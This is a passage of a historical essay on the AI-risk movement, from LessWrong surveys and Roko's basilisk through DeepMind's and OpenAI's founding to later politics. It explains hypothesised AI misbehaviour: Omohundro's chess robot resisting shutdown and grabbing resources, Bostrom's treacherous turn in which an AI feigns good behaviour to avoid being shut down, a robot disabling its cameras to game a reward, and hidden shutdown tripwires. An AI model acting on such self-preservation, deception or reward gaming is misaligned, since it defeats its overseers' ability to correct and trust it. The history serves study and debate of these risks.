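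After five years of blogging, 18% of respondents feared an engineered pandemic more than any other catastrophe, 16.5% chose unfriendly AI and 14% nuclear war. Another member analysed the answers and found that people with more karma, who had been around longer and read more of the Sequences, were more likely to choose AI and expected the singularity sooner. The posts may have persuaded them, or people who already feared AI may have been more likely to stay, and a survey taken at a single moment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

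The respondents were also self-selected. Only 519 could be shown to have posted anything, because the rest had no karma or skipped the question, and some deeply involved people never heard about the survey. If more committed readers were also more likely to fill it in, the share of all readers who put AI first was probably below 16.5%. The large differences are more reliable, since no plausible sampling bias would make a balanced readership appear 89% male.

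Alexander also used the surveys to test whether members had learned to judge their own certainty. In 2011 he asked for the year in which Newton published the *Principia* and how confident people were that their answer was close. On average they were 34% confident, and 42% were right, so they were slightly underconfident. In 2012 he asked when Thomas Bayes was born. Of those who felt about 50% sure, only 17% were right, and people who had been active for two years did no better than newcomers. One question a year is a poor test, but the 2012 result gives little support to the idea that reading the site cured overconfidence. Alexander had already suggested in 2009 that the more advanced techniques brought little practical benefit.

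### Insiders and outsiders

Outsiders often found the site hard to read. A reporter for Harper's (2015) tried and gave up, finding that it "was written as if for aliens". Members had their own vocabulary, much of it from the Sequences, and a newcomer's objection might get a link to a post from 2007 in reply. That saved members from repeating themselves, as Yudkowsky had wanted on SL4, but made it hard to argue with them without reading a great deal first. The New Atlantis criticized these writers for claiming to perfect rationality as well as study it.

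A colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University wrote on Econlib that Hanson seemed to think rationalists should not join together to admire one another. The colleague teased him about the Overcoming Bias meetups, but thought that a group could also fight bias, as at the economists' lunches, where anyone who made a claim had to bet on it or change their mind. The colleague agreed that some rationalist clubs did not practise what they preached, and recalled watching followers of the novelist Ayn Rand expel a dissenting philosopher in 1989.

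The harshest critics called the group a cult. The word had been used for the wider singularity movement, and Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* applied it to Kurzweil's admirers. Yudkowsky rejected Kurzweil's version of the singularity, which he thought offered only more of the same progress and luxuries such as superintelligent servants. But Maisonneuve (2010) wrote that Yudkowsky's version needed a vanguard of rationalists and scientists, and concluded that he was calling for a movement. Members joked about the charge by writing "phyg", which is "cult" with each letter moved thirteen places in the alphabet, apparently so that search engines would not connect the word with the site.

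The charge had some basis. Yudkowsky had founded the site and written most of its core texts, and he could delete what he liked. The institute that employed him also asked readers for money. But only 23% of survey respondents in 2011 had read nearly all of the Sequences, and members regularly voted down and criticised his decisions, including the best-known one, in July 2010.

### Roko's basilisk

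The episode grew out of decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose. Suppose two players each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so it is the rational choice under the standard theory. But if you are playing against an exact copy of yourself, the copy will do whatever you do, so you are choosing between $10 and $1. Yudkowsky had proposed a theory on which such players cooperate, even if a long time separates them.

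A member called Roko worried that if a person today could predict what a future AI would do, the AI might be able to influence that person before it existed. He suggested that an AI built to carry out humanity's extrapolated volition, as Yudkowsky had proposed in 2004, might punish people who had known about existential risk but had not given all their spare income to reduce it. He reasoned that the threat would make people give more, so the AI would arrive sooner and save more lives. Roko took this as a reason not to build that kind of AI. Others named the idea "Roko's basilisk", after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just hearing the argument was supposed to put a person in danger.

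Most people who replied thought the argument failed. Once the AI existed, punishing people would use up resources and could not change what they had already done. The AI would do better to let people believe in the threat and never carry it out.

Yudkowsky replied, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot." He wrote that nobody should think about such blackmail in enough detail to give a superintelligence a motive for it, and that he was banning the post partly to spare people nightmares. Roko had mentioned that one person at the institute was already having them. Yudkowsky deleted the post and the discussion, and kept the subject off the site for several years.

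The ban made the idea famous. RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, said that the members believed in the basilisk, and members could not explain on their own site that most of them did not. In 2014 Slate ran an article calling it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. The Alignment Forum wiki's *Roko's basilisk*, which gives the members' side, points out that people who described them as frightened had produced no evidence apart from the ban. Members also blamed Yudkowsky. One wrote in *Today's xkcd* that he had no right to complain about people learning of it from RationalWiki when he had censored it for years.

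Yudkowsky later said that he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko. By his account, he never thought Roko's version was right, but he was shocked that somebody who believed he had found an idea that would get people tortured had promptly published it. His 2010 comment only partly fits this account, because in it he also wrote that the post might really give superintelligences more reason to do evil things. Outsiders were wrong about what most members believed, but they had good reason to think that the founder took some version of the danger seriously.

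### The *New York Observer* article

In July 2012 the *New York Observer* put the community on its cover under the headline "Faith, Hope, and Singularity". The article portrayed Yudkowsky as messianic, gave his IQ as 143, and dwelt on the love lives of the New York and Berkeley groups. Members discussed it in *Article about LW faith hope and singularity*. One complained that the reporter had talked to people at a private party without saying who she was. Another found the piece "very nice", and a third was impressed that a gossip paper had printed almost nothing false. Readers from London, Edinburgh and Toronto did not recognise their own meetups in it.

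Yudkowsky called the article tabloid reporting and removed the link from the discussion to avoid rewarding the paper with publicity. Members objected, and the person who had posted the link put it back. One of these members had looked for the article out of curiosity after a newcomer said they had joined because of it, and had posted a link in another thread.

Members then argued about Yudkowsky, who had written about having several relationships at once in his notes to the Harry Potter story. One donor objected that the institute presented itself as the charity that did the most good per dollar and that Yudkowsky was its public face, so every reader he put off meant less money for preventing a catastrophe. Another member liked having a leader who did not tailor every remark to avoid offending people who might be useful, and worried that if Yudkowsky had to watch what he said, he would enjoy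 writing less and do less of it.

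## First contacts with AI researchers, donors and DeepMind, 2007–2013

Few respondents to LessWrong's 2011 survey worked in AI, but by then the arguments had reached some people who built AI or directed large donations. A panel of leading academic researchers considered the idea of an intelligence explosion and was sceptical. One man who had followed the online discussions co-founded an AI company, and a co-founder of Skype became a major donor to the Singularity Institute. The head of a charity evaluator spent years explaining why he would not recommend the institute, and later changed his mind about the risk.

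### Why a chess robot might resist being turned off

In March 2008 Steve Omohundro, who ran the Palo Alto company Self-Aware Systems, spoke to AGI researchers at a workshop in Memphis. Another speaker, on military robots, had suggested that some listeners might rather hear about chess machines. Omohundro told them that a chess robot could be dangerous too. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2008) sets out the full argument, and *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009) gives the ten-minute version.

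Bostrom had already argued that a paperclip-making machine would protect its goal. Omohundro wanted to show that almost any goal leads to several such tendencies, whatever the machine is made of. He called them drives, meaning tendencies a system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. He assumed only that an intelligent system has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it.

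If the robot's goal is to play good chess, it has a strong reason to improve its own software, because a faster algorithm would help it in every future game. But a careless change could alter its goal and spoil those games, so it also has a reason to study itself first and work out exactly what its goal is. Omohundro thought it hopeless to forbid such changes, because a clever enough machine would look for a way around the ban, perhaps by building a second program to do what it could not do itself.

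The robot would also try to make its preferences consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, using up fuel without ending up better off by their own standards. Economists have proved that an agent avoids this kind of waste only if it acts as though it gives every outcome a number, called its utility, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Markets and evolution remove only the inconsistencies that a rival is currently exploiting, but Omohundro expected that a machine able to examine its own design would look for all of them.

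Such a machine would normally protect its list of utilities, for the same reason that Bostrom's would protect its goal of making paperclips. Omohundro mentioned a few exceptions, one of them from Carl Shulman, who also worked with the Singularity Institute. Shulman had pointed out that a machine might deter attacks by giving itself a desire for revenge and letting its opponents see that desire.

Self-protection follows in the same way. If the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if left on and none if turned off, resisting with even a 1% chance of success is worth 10 games on average, while giving in is worth none. The designers could make the robot count resistance as a loss of 20 games, but it would still resist whenever its chance of success was above 2%. Finally, more computers, energy and materials would help with chess, as with almost anything else, and the goal gives the robot no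 reason to care whom it takes them from.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the point about being turned off. Omohundro had expected adults to agree that this was a problem and start designing safer systems. Instead, some people in his audiences stood up, red in the face, and screamed at him.

A calmer objection is that Omohundro's conclusion depends heavily on his definition of an AI. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, pointed out in 2012 that Omohundro's paper defines an AI as something that acts in the world to pursue goals. Plenty of useful software doesn't fit that description. People are also intelligent and have goals, yet few try to gather resources without limit. Omohundro could answer that evolution left people inconsistent, but engineers might leave a machine inconsistent too.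 His argument doesn't show how closely a real machine would resemble the ideal pursuer of goals it describes.

### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. He set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 people, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz and Margaret Boden. The panel also included Sebastian Thrun, who had talked about his driverless car at the 2006 Singularity Summit, but not Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Omohundro.

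One group examined fears about the long-term results of AI research, including loss of control. Another looked at nearer-term problems, such as privacy and criminal uses of AI, and a third at law and ethics, for example who should pay when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake. They worked by email and telephone for several months, then met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. Biologists had met there in 1975, during a moratorium on some of their own research, to discuss the dangers of altering genes. The AI researchers felt no such urgency and described progress in their field as somewhat disappointing.

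Horvitz and Selman wrote in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), that the panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The long-term group suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm". The report does not explain this comfort beyond its remarks about slow progress. Some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely one was. The panel also saw value in finding better ways to check what complex systems would do.

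The scepticism of 25 leading researchers carries some weight because they knew better than anyone how little their machines could do, but it would carry more if they had published their reasons, as Hanson had. In a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist. He said that five years after the panel, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because computer vision was finally starting to work. Their earlier confidence therefore seems to have rested largely on the pace of progress at the time. The panel also led to a long-running study of AI's effects, according to Horvitz (2014) in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*.

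### A survey and a philosophy paper

People who studied catastrophes were much more worried. In July 2008 Bostrom's institute held a conference in Oxford, where he and Ćirković launched the book containing Yudkowsky's two chapters. Participants filled in an informal questionnaire about disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, published the median answers, some of which were:

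| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Any cause | Not asked | Not asked | 19% |

AI was the only cause for which the last two figures were equal. The typical respondent apparently thought that an AI capable of killing a billion people would probably kill everybody, as Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's arguments imply. Some respondents wanted governments to avoid funding AI and other new technologies, while others wanted crash programmes to get these technologies into the right hands first.

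Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating the results with caution. They did not state how many people had answered, and they left out blanks, some of which may have meant zero. More importantly, people who attend a conference on global catastrophes are likely to think catastrophes are probable, so the survey is better evidence of what this group believed than of the risk itself. Yudkowsky spoke at the conference.

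The arguments also reached academic philosophy in 2010, when David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher famous for his work on consciousness, published a long article on the singularity. He argued that there will be human-level AI, that it will lead to AI above the human level, and that this will lead to superintelligence. He made each claim on the condition that nothing intervenes, such as a war or a decision not to build the machines. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, so someone who rejected Kurzweil's dates could still accept the argument.

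The last step needs the most support. It assumes that people can keep extending whatever method produced the first smarter machine, and that a more intelligent machine is proportionately better at designing its successor. Hanson had questioned this in 1998. A symposium on the article drew 26 contributions, and Chalmers replied to them in *The Singularity*. Chalmers, a well-known philosopher, had restated Good's 45-year-old argument in a form that his colleagues could criticise premise by premise.

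### Shane Legg and the founding of DeepMind

Shane Legg, a researcher from New Zealand, had known the people on the mailing lists for years. Around 2000 he had worked at Webmind, the AI company of Ben Goertzel, one of SL4's regulars. Later he joined the discussions on Overcoming Bias. In 2008 he finished a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence* under Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist working in Switzerland. It built on a definition the two had published together, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They wrote this as

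Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and that gives out a limited total reward. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit of length halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for more. Nobody can calculate K in general, so the formula is a definition and not a practical test. It also doesn't restrict what the rewards are for, so a machine could be extremely intelligent by this measure and still have a goal that people hate.

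Hutter had designed a theoretical agent, AIXI, that would get as much reward as possible. Yudkowsky (2012) wrote in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that conversations with people from the Singularity Institute led Hutter to accept that AIXI would kill its users and take control of its own reward button. Yudkowsky called him a rare exception, since most designers answered such criticism by saying they had meant something else. This is only Yudkowsky's account, but it suggests that some AI theorists would listen to the institute when it put its objection in their terms.

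At University College London, Legg met Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy who had run a video game company and then earned a doctorate in neuroscience. In September 2010 they founded DeepMind in London with Mustafa Suleyman, who was more interested in practical problems, such as hospital nurses' pagers. The website Neuron Makers quotes their stated mission as "solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else". UnHerd's *Demis Hassabis* (2026) says people considered building AGI an outlandish aim at the time.

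That made money hard to find. According to *Book Review*, a blogger's review of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Peter Thiel. Thiel invested. Another review of Mallaby's history, published on LessWrong as *Book review*, reports that Thiel liked the company partly because hardly anyone else would have backed it. By late 2012 he had decided against investing more, because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream.

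Hassabis told Mallaby he was "fed up with scrambling around" for money, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Sir Demis Hassabis*. He decided to go to Google, get its computers and "solve intelligence". Talks began in the autumn of 2013, and Google bought DeepMind in early 2014.

The institute had spent a decade warning that carelessly built AI could kill everyone, and its founder and its conference then helped a new AI company find its first major investor. This was more consistent than it sounds, because Yudkowsky had long thought that somebody would build AGI and wanted the builders to understand the danger. Legg did understand it, and told a LessWrong interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century, ahead of engineered diseases. Hassabis's position is less clear. Mallaby writes that he "was never part of the Singularity crowd", but that he shared its hope that one careful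 group would build superintelligence before anybody else. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, so this may partly reflect how Hassabis likes to describe himself. DeepMind might well have found another investor, but few people in 2010 were willing to fund an attempt at AGI, and the founders met one of them through the Summit.

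### Jaan Tallinn and the Cambridge centre

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, became interested in AI risk through Yudkowsky's blog posts. He defended the institute to Karnofsky in a conversation published by GiveWell (2011). Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, who led work on AGI at Google, as evidence that people in the field took Yudkowsky seriously. Looks had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right!"

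Tallinn also wanted researchers to develop "tripwires", automatic mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it behaved unexpectedly. These would have to stay hidden from the AI, which gets harder as the AI gets cleverer. He accepted that nobody could yet judge how useful such tools would be, because nobody knew what kind of AI they would have to stop. Karnofsky replied that this uncertainty was exactly his problem with the institute's work.

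That year Tallinn shared a taxi in Copenhagen with the philosopher Huw Price, and said he thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from cancer or heart disease. Price was about to take up a chair at Cambridge. In 2012 the two founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk there with Martin Rees, the astronomer whose estimate of 50% Bostrom had cited at Stanford. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also lists Tallinn as a major donor to the Singularity Institute. The institute's name still put many academics off, but the new centre gave the subject a second base at an old university.

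### GiveWell and effective altruism

Karnofsky had started GiveWell with Elie Hassenfeld in 2007 to find charities that could prove they did a lot of good with each dollar. Their early contacts included Carl Shulman and Michael Vassar, who later became the institute's president. Shulman and Vassar pointed Karnofsky to an essay of about five pages in which Bostrom made the same utilitarian case for reducing existential risk that he put to the philanthropists at Stanford. When Karnofsky tried such arguments on his friends, they mostly thought the arguments were crazy but hard to refute.

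These acquaintances helped to form effective altruism. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky recalled that in 2007 they were interested mainly in rationality and less in altruism. In 2010 LessWrong published an article arguing for generous, effective giving, then held an essay contest on efficient charity. Meanwhile, philosophers in Oxford started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income, and 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do the most good. Both became full-time organisations in 2012, and the name "effective altruism" caught on the following year. The movement therefore included both people who wanted to buy malaria nets and people who wanted to prevent extinction. They agreed that donors should compare causes instead of giving to whichever appealed to them.

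The institute's supporters asked GiveWell to assess it. GiveWell (2010) answered that the risks and benefits of AI were enormous and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But Karnofsky did not consider the institute a good use of donors' money.

### Tools and agents

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published in May 2012, Karnofsky (2012) argued that the institute's plan was itself dangerous. Even if the institute built a superintelligence it believed to be friendly, and 100 of the best-qualified people in the world checked the proof of this, he thought switching it on would lead to disaster more than 90% of the time. His reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. The proof could contain an error, its definition of "friendly" could be wrong, or the machine could misunderstand the world in a way that showed only after it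 had begun to change things.

Karnofsky preferred what he called tool AI. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who can ignore it. An agent would work out the best route and then drive. He thought programmers could normally keep the calculation and leave out the action. He argued that an AGI built this way would have no reason to trick anybody, and that it could help people design a safe agent and test it in stages. He complained that the institute had published almost nothing on the idea and had assumed that AGI would be an agent.

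Karnofsky also suspected that more limited AI would change the world so much that any theory written in 2012 would become irrelevant. He compared the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. He argued that programmers usually judge a program's intelligence by how well it does what people want, so a successful AGI might turn out friendly without a separate theory of friendliness.

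The organisation itself did not impress him. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Few experts endorsed its views, and its two famous supporters, Thiel and Kurzweil, seemed to disagree with them. He had read most of the Sequences and enjoyed them, but he compared them to good essays about basketball, which an author could write without being able to play. He also rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of saving the world justified a donation, and noted that the institute's leaders rejected it too.

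Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new director, conceded much of the criticism of its management. In the comments on Muehlhauser (2012), *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, the institute said its board had reported the theft despite expecting to lose donors as a result. The institute was now hiring a bookkeeper.

Yudkowsky answered the argument about tools by saying he thought "show me a plan" sounded safe only because it was in English. If an AI recommends a protein to cure cancer, no human can check the reasoning behind it. A programmer would therefore have to tell the AI what counts as a good explanation, and could get that wrong. He borrowed an example from another reader, in which a sick man asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The AI tells him that he will soon die whatever he does, and he kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

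The example assumes that the AI chooses its words for their effect on the patient, which Karnofsky's tool was not supposed to do. But Yudkowsky was right that somebody would have to design the explaining step, and Karnofsky had said little about how. Yudkowsky also pointed out that most software already acts without human approval. Cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs buy shares faster than anyone could approve the orders. Muehlhauser added that even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh could build an agent.

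Events have supported both sides. The first popular language models mostly answered questions, as Karnofsky's tools would have, but by 2026 companies were selling agents that carried out long tasks on their own. But Karnofsky was right about the value of experiments. Researchers have learned much of what they now know about how AI systems misbehave by testing real systems, and very little from proofs about hypothetical ones.

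### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

In 2012 Karnofsky took the lack of expert support as a sign that experts knew of strong counterarguments and had not bothered to publish them. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. He got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's questions or afraid of looking foolish, and had no particular reasons for dismissing the questions. That year he and two scientific advisers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (later a co-founder of Anthropic), also met the institute's staff to discuss its strategy.

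The reaction to a book that Bostrom published in 2014 did most to convince Karnofsky, who had expected AI researchers to ignore it or criticize it harshly. He also became less confident in tool AI, because reinforcement learning seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, and programmers could not easily see how the new neural networks reached their answers. Karnofsky (2016) announced the change that September in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. By then he was directing grants at the Open Philanthropy Project, which had grown out of GiveWell.

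Karnofsky now believed that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the problem than Bostrom and the staff of the institute. This removed a reason to dismiss their arguments but did not show that the arguments were sound. He admitted that his changing social circle had also played a part, though he considered it minor. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

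## From a philosophy book to national politics, 2014–2026

Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the book that surprised Karnofsky, in July 2014. By the following January, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had all warned the public about AI. In September 2026, a US senator proposed up to 20 years in prison for anyone who builds a superintelligence, and the president called the danger a hoax. Most of the arguments were still the ones from the mailing lists, but more powerful people were now making them, and AI could do far more.

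### Bostrom's book

Bostrom opened *Superintelligence* with a fable about some sparrows who decide to raise an owl, which could help them build their nests and watch out for the cat. One of them asks whether they should first work out how to tame it. The others think finding an owl's egg will be hard enough, and fly off to look for one.

In much of the book, Bostrom named older arguments. He used "orthogonality thesis" for the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, which he had illustrated with park benches in 1998 and paperclips in 2003. He called Omohundro's drives "instrumental convergence". Yudkowsky had worried in 2006 that a machine might please people only until it could make its own smiley faces, and Bostrom called such a change a "treacherous turn". In Bostrom's version, the AI behaves well while it is weak so that its makers won't shut it down.

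That argument is hard to answer and hard to test, because a treacherous machine looks just like a friendly one until it turns against people. Bostrom wrote in the preface that many of the points in the book were probably wrong. But he had become more worried since 2003, when he wanted people to build a friendly superintelligence as soon as possible. He now compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb, and wanted research on controlling AI to get ahead of research on building it.

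The book reached people who would never have joined SL4, partly because an Oxford professor had written it. Exame, a Brazilian business magazine, calls it the most influential academic treatment of the subject. Many people came to know the ideas without knowing where they came from. In the same article, Exame credits James Barrat, an American journalist, with coining "intelligence explosion" in a 2013 book, although Good had used the phrase in print 48 years earlier.

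Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, tweeted in August 2014 that the book was worth reading and that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Gates was calmer. Xataka, a Spanish technology site, quoted him as saying that machines would at first do many jobs without being superintelligent, and would become a concern a few decades later.

### Four scientists and a meeting in Puerto Rico

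In May 2014, shortly before the book came out, *The Independent* published an article by Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The occasion was *Transcendence*, a film in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist who becomes a computer program. The four credited Good with the idea of machines that keep improving their own design, and Vinge with the word "singularity". They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They argued that if aliens announced they would arrive in a few decades, nobody would just tell them to call when they got here, yet people were treating AI more or less that way.

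They also complained that hardly anyone did serious research on the problem outside four small nonprofit institutes: MIRI, Bostrom's institute, the Cambridge centre and the new Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn had founded with three others. Hawking was the most famous of the four scientists but was not an expert on AI. Russell probably had more influence with other researchers, because many of them had learned the subject from the textbook he co-wrote.

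In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute invited researchers from universities and companies to Puerto Rico to meet people who had been worrying about superintelligence for years. An open letter came out of the meeting. Its signatories asked for more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". According to Xataka, they included Hawking, Musk and Hassabis, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the researchers behind the revival of neural networks.

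Six years before the letter, the AAAI panel had suggested telling the public how comfortable scientists felt. The letter marked a real change, but its requests were very modest. It did not mention extinction, so people who thought extinction absurd could sign it. LeCun signed it, and in 2023 he told the BBC that the idea of AI taking over the world was "preposterously ridiculous".

Days after the meeting, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research, a hundred times what Thiel had given the Singularity Institute in 2006. That summer the Future of Life Institute used part of the money, with a contribution from the Open Philanthropy Project, to fund 37 of the nearly 300 research teams that had applied, so a professor could now work on AI safety with an ordinary research grant.

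### The founding of OpenAI

Musk also distrusted Google, which had bought DeepMind. So did Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Bostrom's book. In May he told Musk in an email that he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if somebody other than Google did it first.

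In December they and several others announced OpenAI, a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges, some from Thiel. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been critical to the decision to start it, and had perhaps done more than anyone to speed up AGI. He may have been teasing a critic, but his reasoning in 2015 was close to the Singularity Institute's, in that he wanted anyone who built a superintelligence to have thought about the danger.

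Any group can reason like this about its rivals, and three groups that wanted more safety each added a competitor. DeepMind's founders had hoped to be the one careful group, and OpenAI's founders did not want to leave the job to DeepMind. In 2021 some of OpenAI's staff left to start Anthropic, which has since presented itself as the more responsible company, as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) recounts.

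### Accidents with a cleaning robot

Dario Amodei, later Anthropic's chief executive, was at Google in June 2016 when he and five colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They used a cleaning robot to explain five ways in which a machine trained by reinforcement learning might cause an accident:

- It might knock over a vase because going straight through it is quicker.
- If it gets a reward for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own cameras.
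- Its owner can't check every decision, such as which objects on the floor are rubbish and which are lost phones.
- While trying out new ways to mop, it might put the wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Habits that it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

A robot that switches off its cameras has the same fault as Lenat's Eurisko program, which raised its score without making discoveries. The example of the office and the factory is a more believable version of the tank story. Amodei and his colleagues knew the older literature and cited Bostrom, but they wrote that people could discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios. This approach made the subject acceptable to engineers, who could test the problems on small programs. It also left open whether solving these problems would help with a machine much cleverer than its makers.

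### What AI researchers thought

Andrew Ng, who had been on the AAAI panel and was now chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, was the best-known sceptic. In 2015 he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He thought nobody could see a path from the software of the day to a machine with a will of its own, so nobody could do useful work on controlling one. He also thought talk of killer robots drew attention away from people who would lose their jobs.

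Russell replied that the world was already spending billions on the trip to Mars, and that somebody should ask what the travellers would breathe. His reply holds only if the trip is fairly close or the preparations take a long time. Ng's argument was about timing, so it gave sceptics less reason to be calm in 2026, when AI agents could do a day's programming, than it had in 2015.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to find out how many experts agreed with Bostrom. In 2016 he asked 193 fellows of the AAAI when they expected a superintelligence, and 80 answered. None expected one within ten years, 7.5% expected one in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. He published the results in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline saying that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. Russell and the political scientist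 Allan Dafoe objected that he hadn't asked the fellows whether it was a threat, which someone could believe even if they thought it was thirty years away.

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a small research group that began with MIRI's support, surveyed people who had published at leading machine learning conferences. Among other questions, they asked how likely the long-run result of human-level AI was to be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example.

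| Survey | People contacted | Replies | Response rate | Median chance of an extremely bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | About 4,270 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | About 18,500 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |

The median stayed the same for seven years, even though ChatGPT came out between the second and third surveys. Most of the people contacted did not reply, and those who did may have been more worried than the rest. Even so, the replies make it hard to argue that only outsiders took the possibility seriously.

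The numbers are also unreliable because they depend on how the question is worded. In 2022 and 2023 Grace's team asked some researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others how likely this was to happen because people could not control AI, and the median was 10%. The second outcome is only one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. The researchers had made the same mistake as the students who were asked about Linda the bank teller.

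### Two letters and a summit

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. A week later the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking every laboratory to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tallinn, Tegmark and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it, as did Musk, who was setting up his own AI company at the time, but no company paused its training.

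On 1 May 2023 *The New York Times* reported that Hinton, then 75, had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had worked on neural networks for fifty years. He told the paper that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He had known the argument about AI risk since at least 2015, when he signed the letter from Puerto Rico, but it was the new models that changed his mind.

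At the end of that month the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. In 2015 people could sign a letter about AI safety without accepting that AI might kill everyone, but this statement was specifically about that risk.

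In *The Artificiality of Alignment*, the machine learning researcher Jessica Dai complained that reporters mixed speculation about extinction with harms that were already happening. She thought the companies' research on alignment, meaning getting AI to do what people want, was mostly solving the old problem of building something customers would pay for. Ng told an Australian newspaper that October that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they wanted laws that would hurt competitors who gave their models away. That might explain why a company would sign, but not why Hinton, who had just given up his job, or the academics with nothing to sell would.

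Governments reacted within months. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in May, and in November he held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the country house where Good and Turing had broken codes during the Second World War. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test new models.

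This official phase was short. Two summits later, in Paris in February 2025, US vice president JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how the international meetings turned to investment and national sovereignty while the US federal government began opposing states that tried to regulate the most advanced AI.

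### The end of the Oxford institute

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, less than six months after the Bletchley summit. Its staff blamed the university's philosophy faculty, which had stopped it from raising money or hiring in 2020 and later declined to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The freeze came more than two years before Bostrom published his racist email from 1996, so the email can't have started the institute's problems, though it probably made them worse. By the time the institute closed, research on AI risk no longer depended on it, and its former researchers were working at AI companies, at other nonprofits and in government.

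### Yudkowsky asks for a ban

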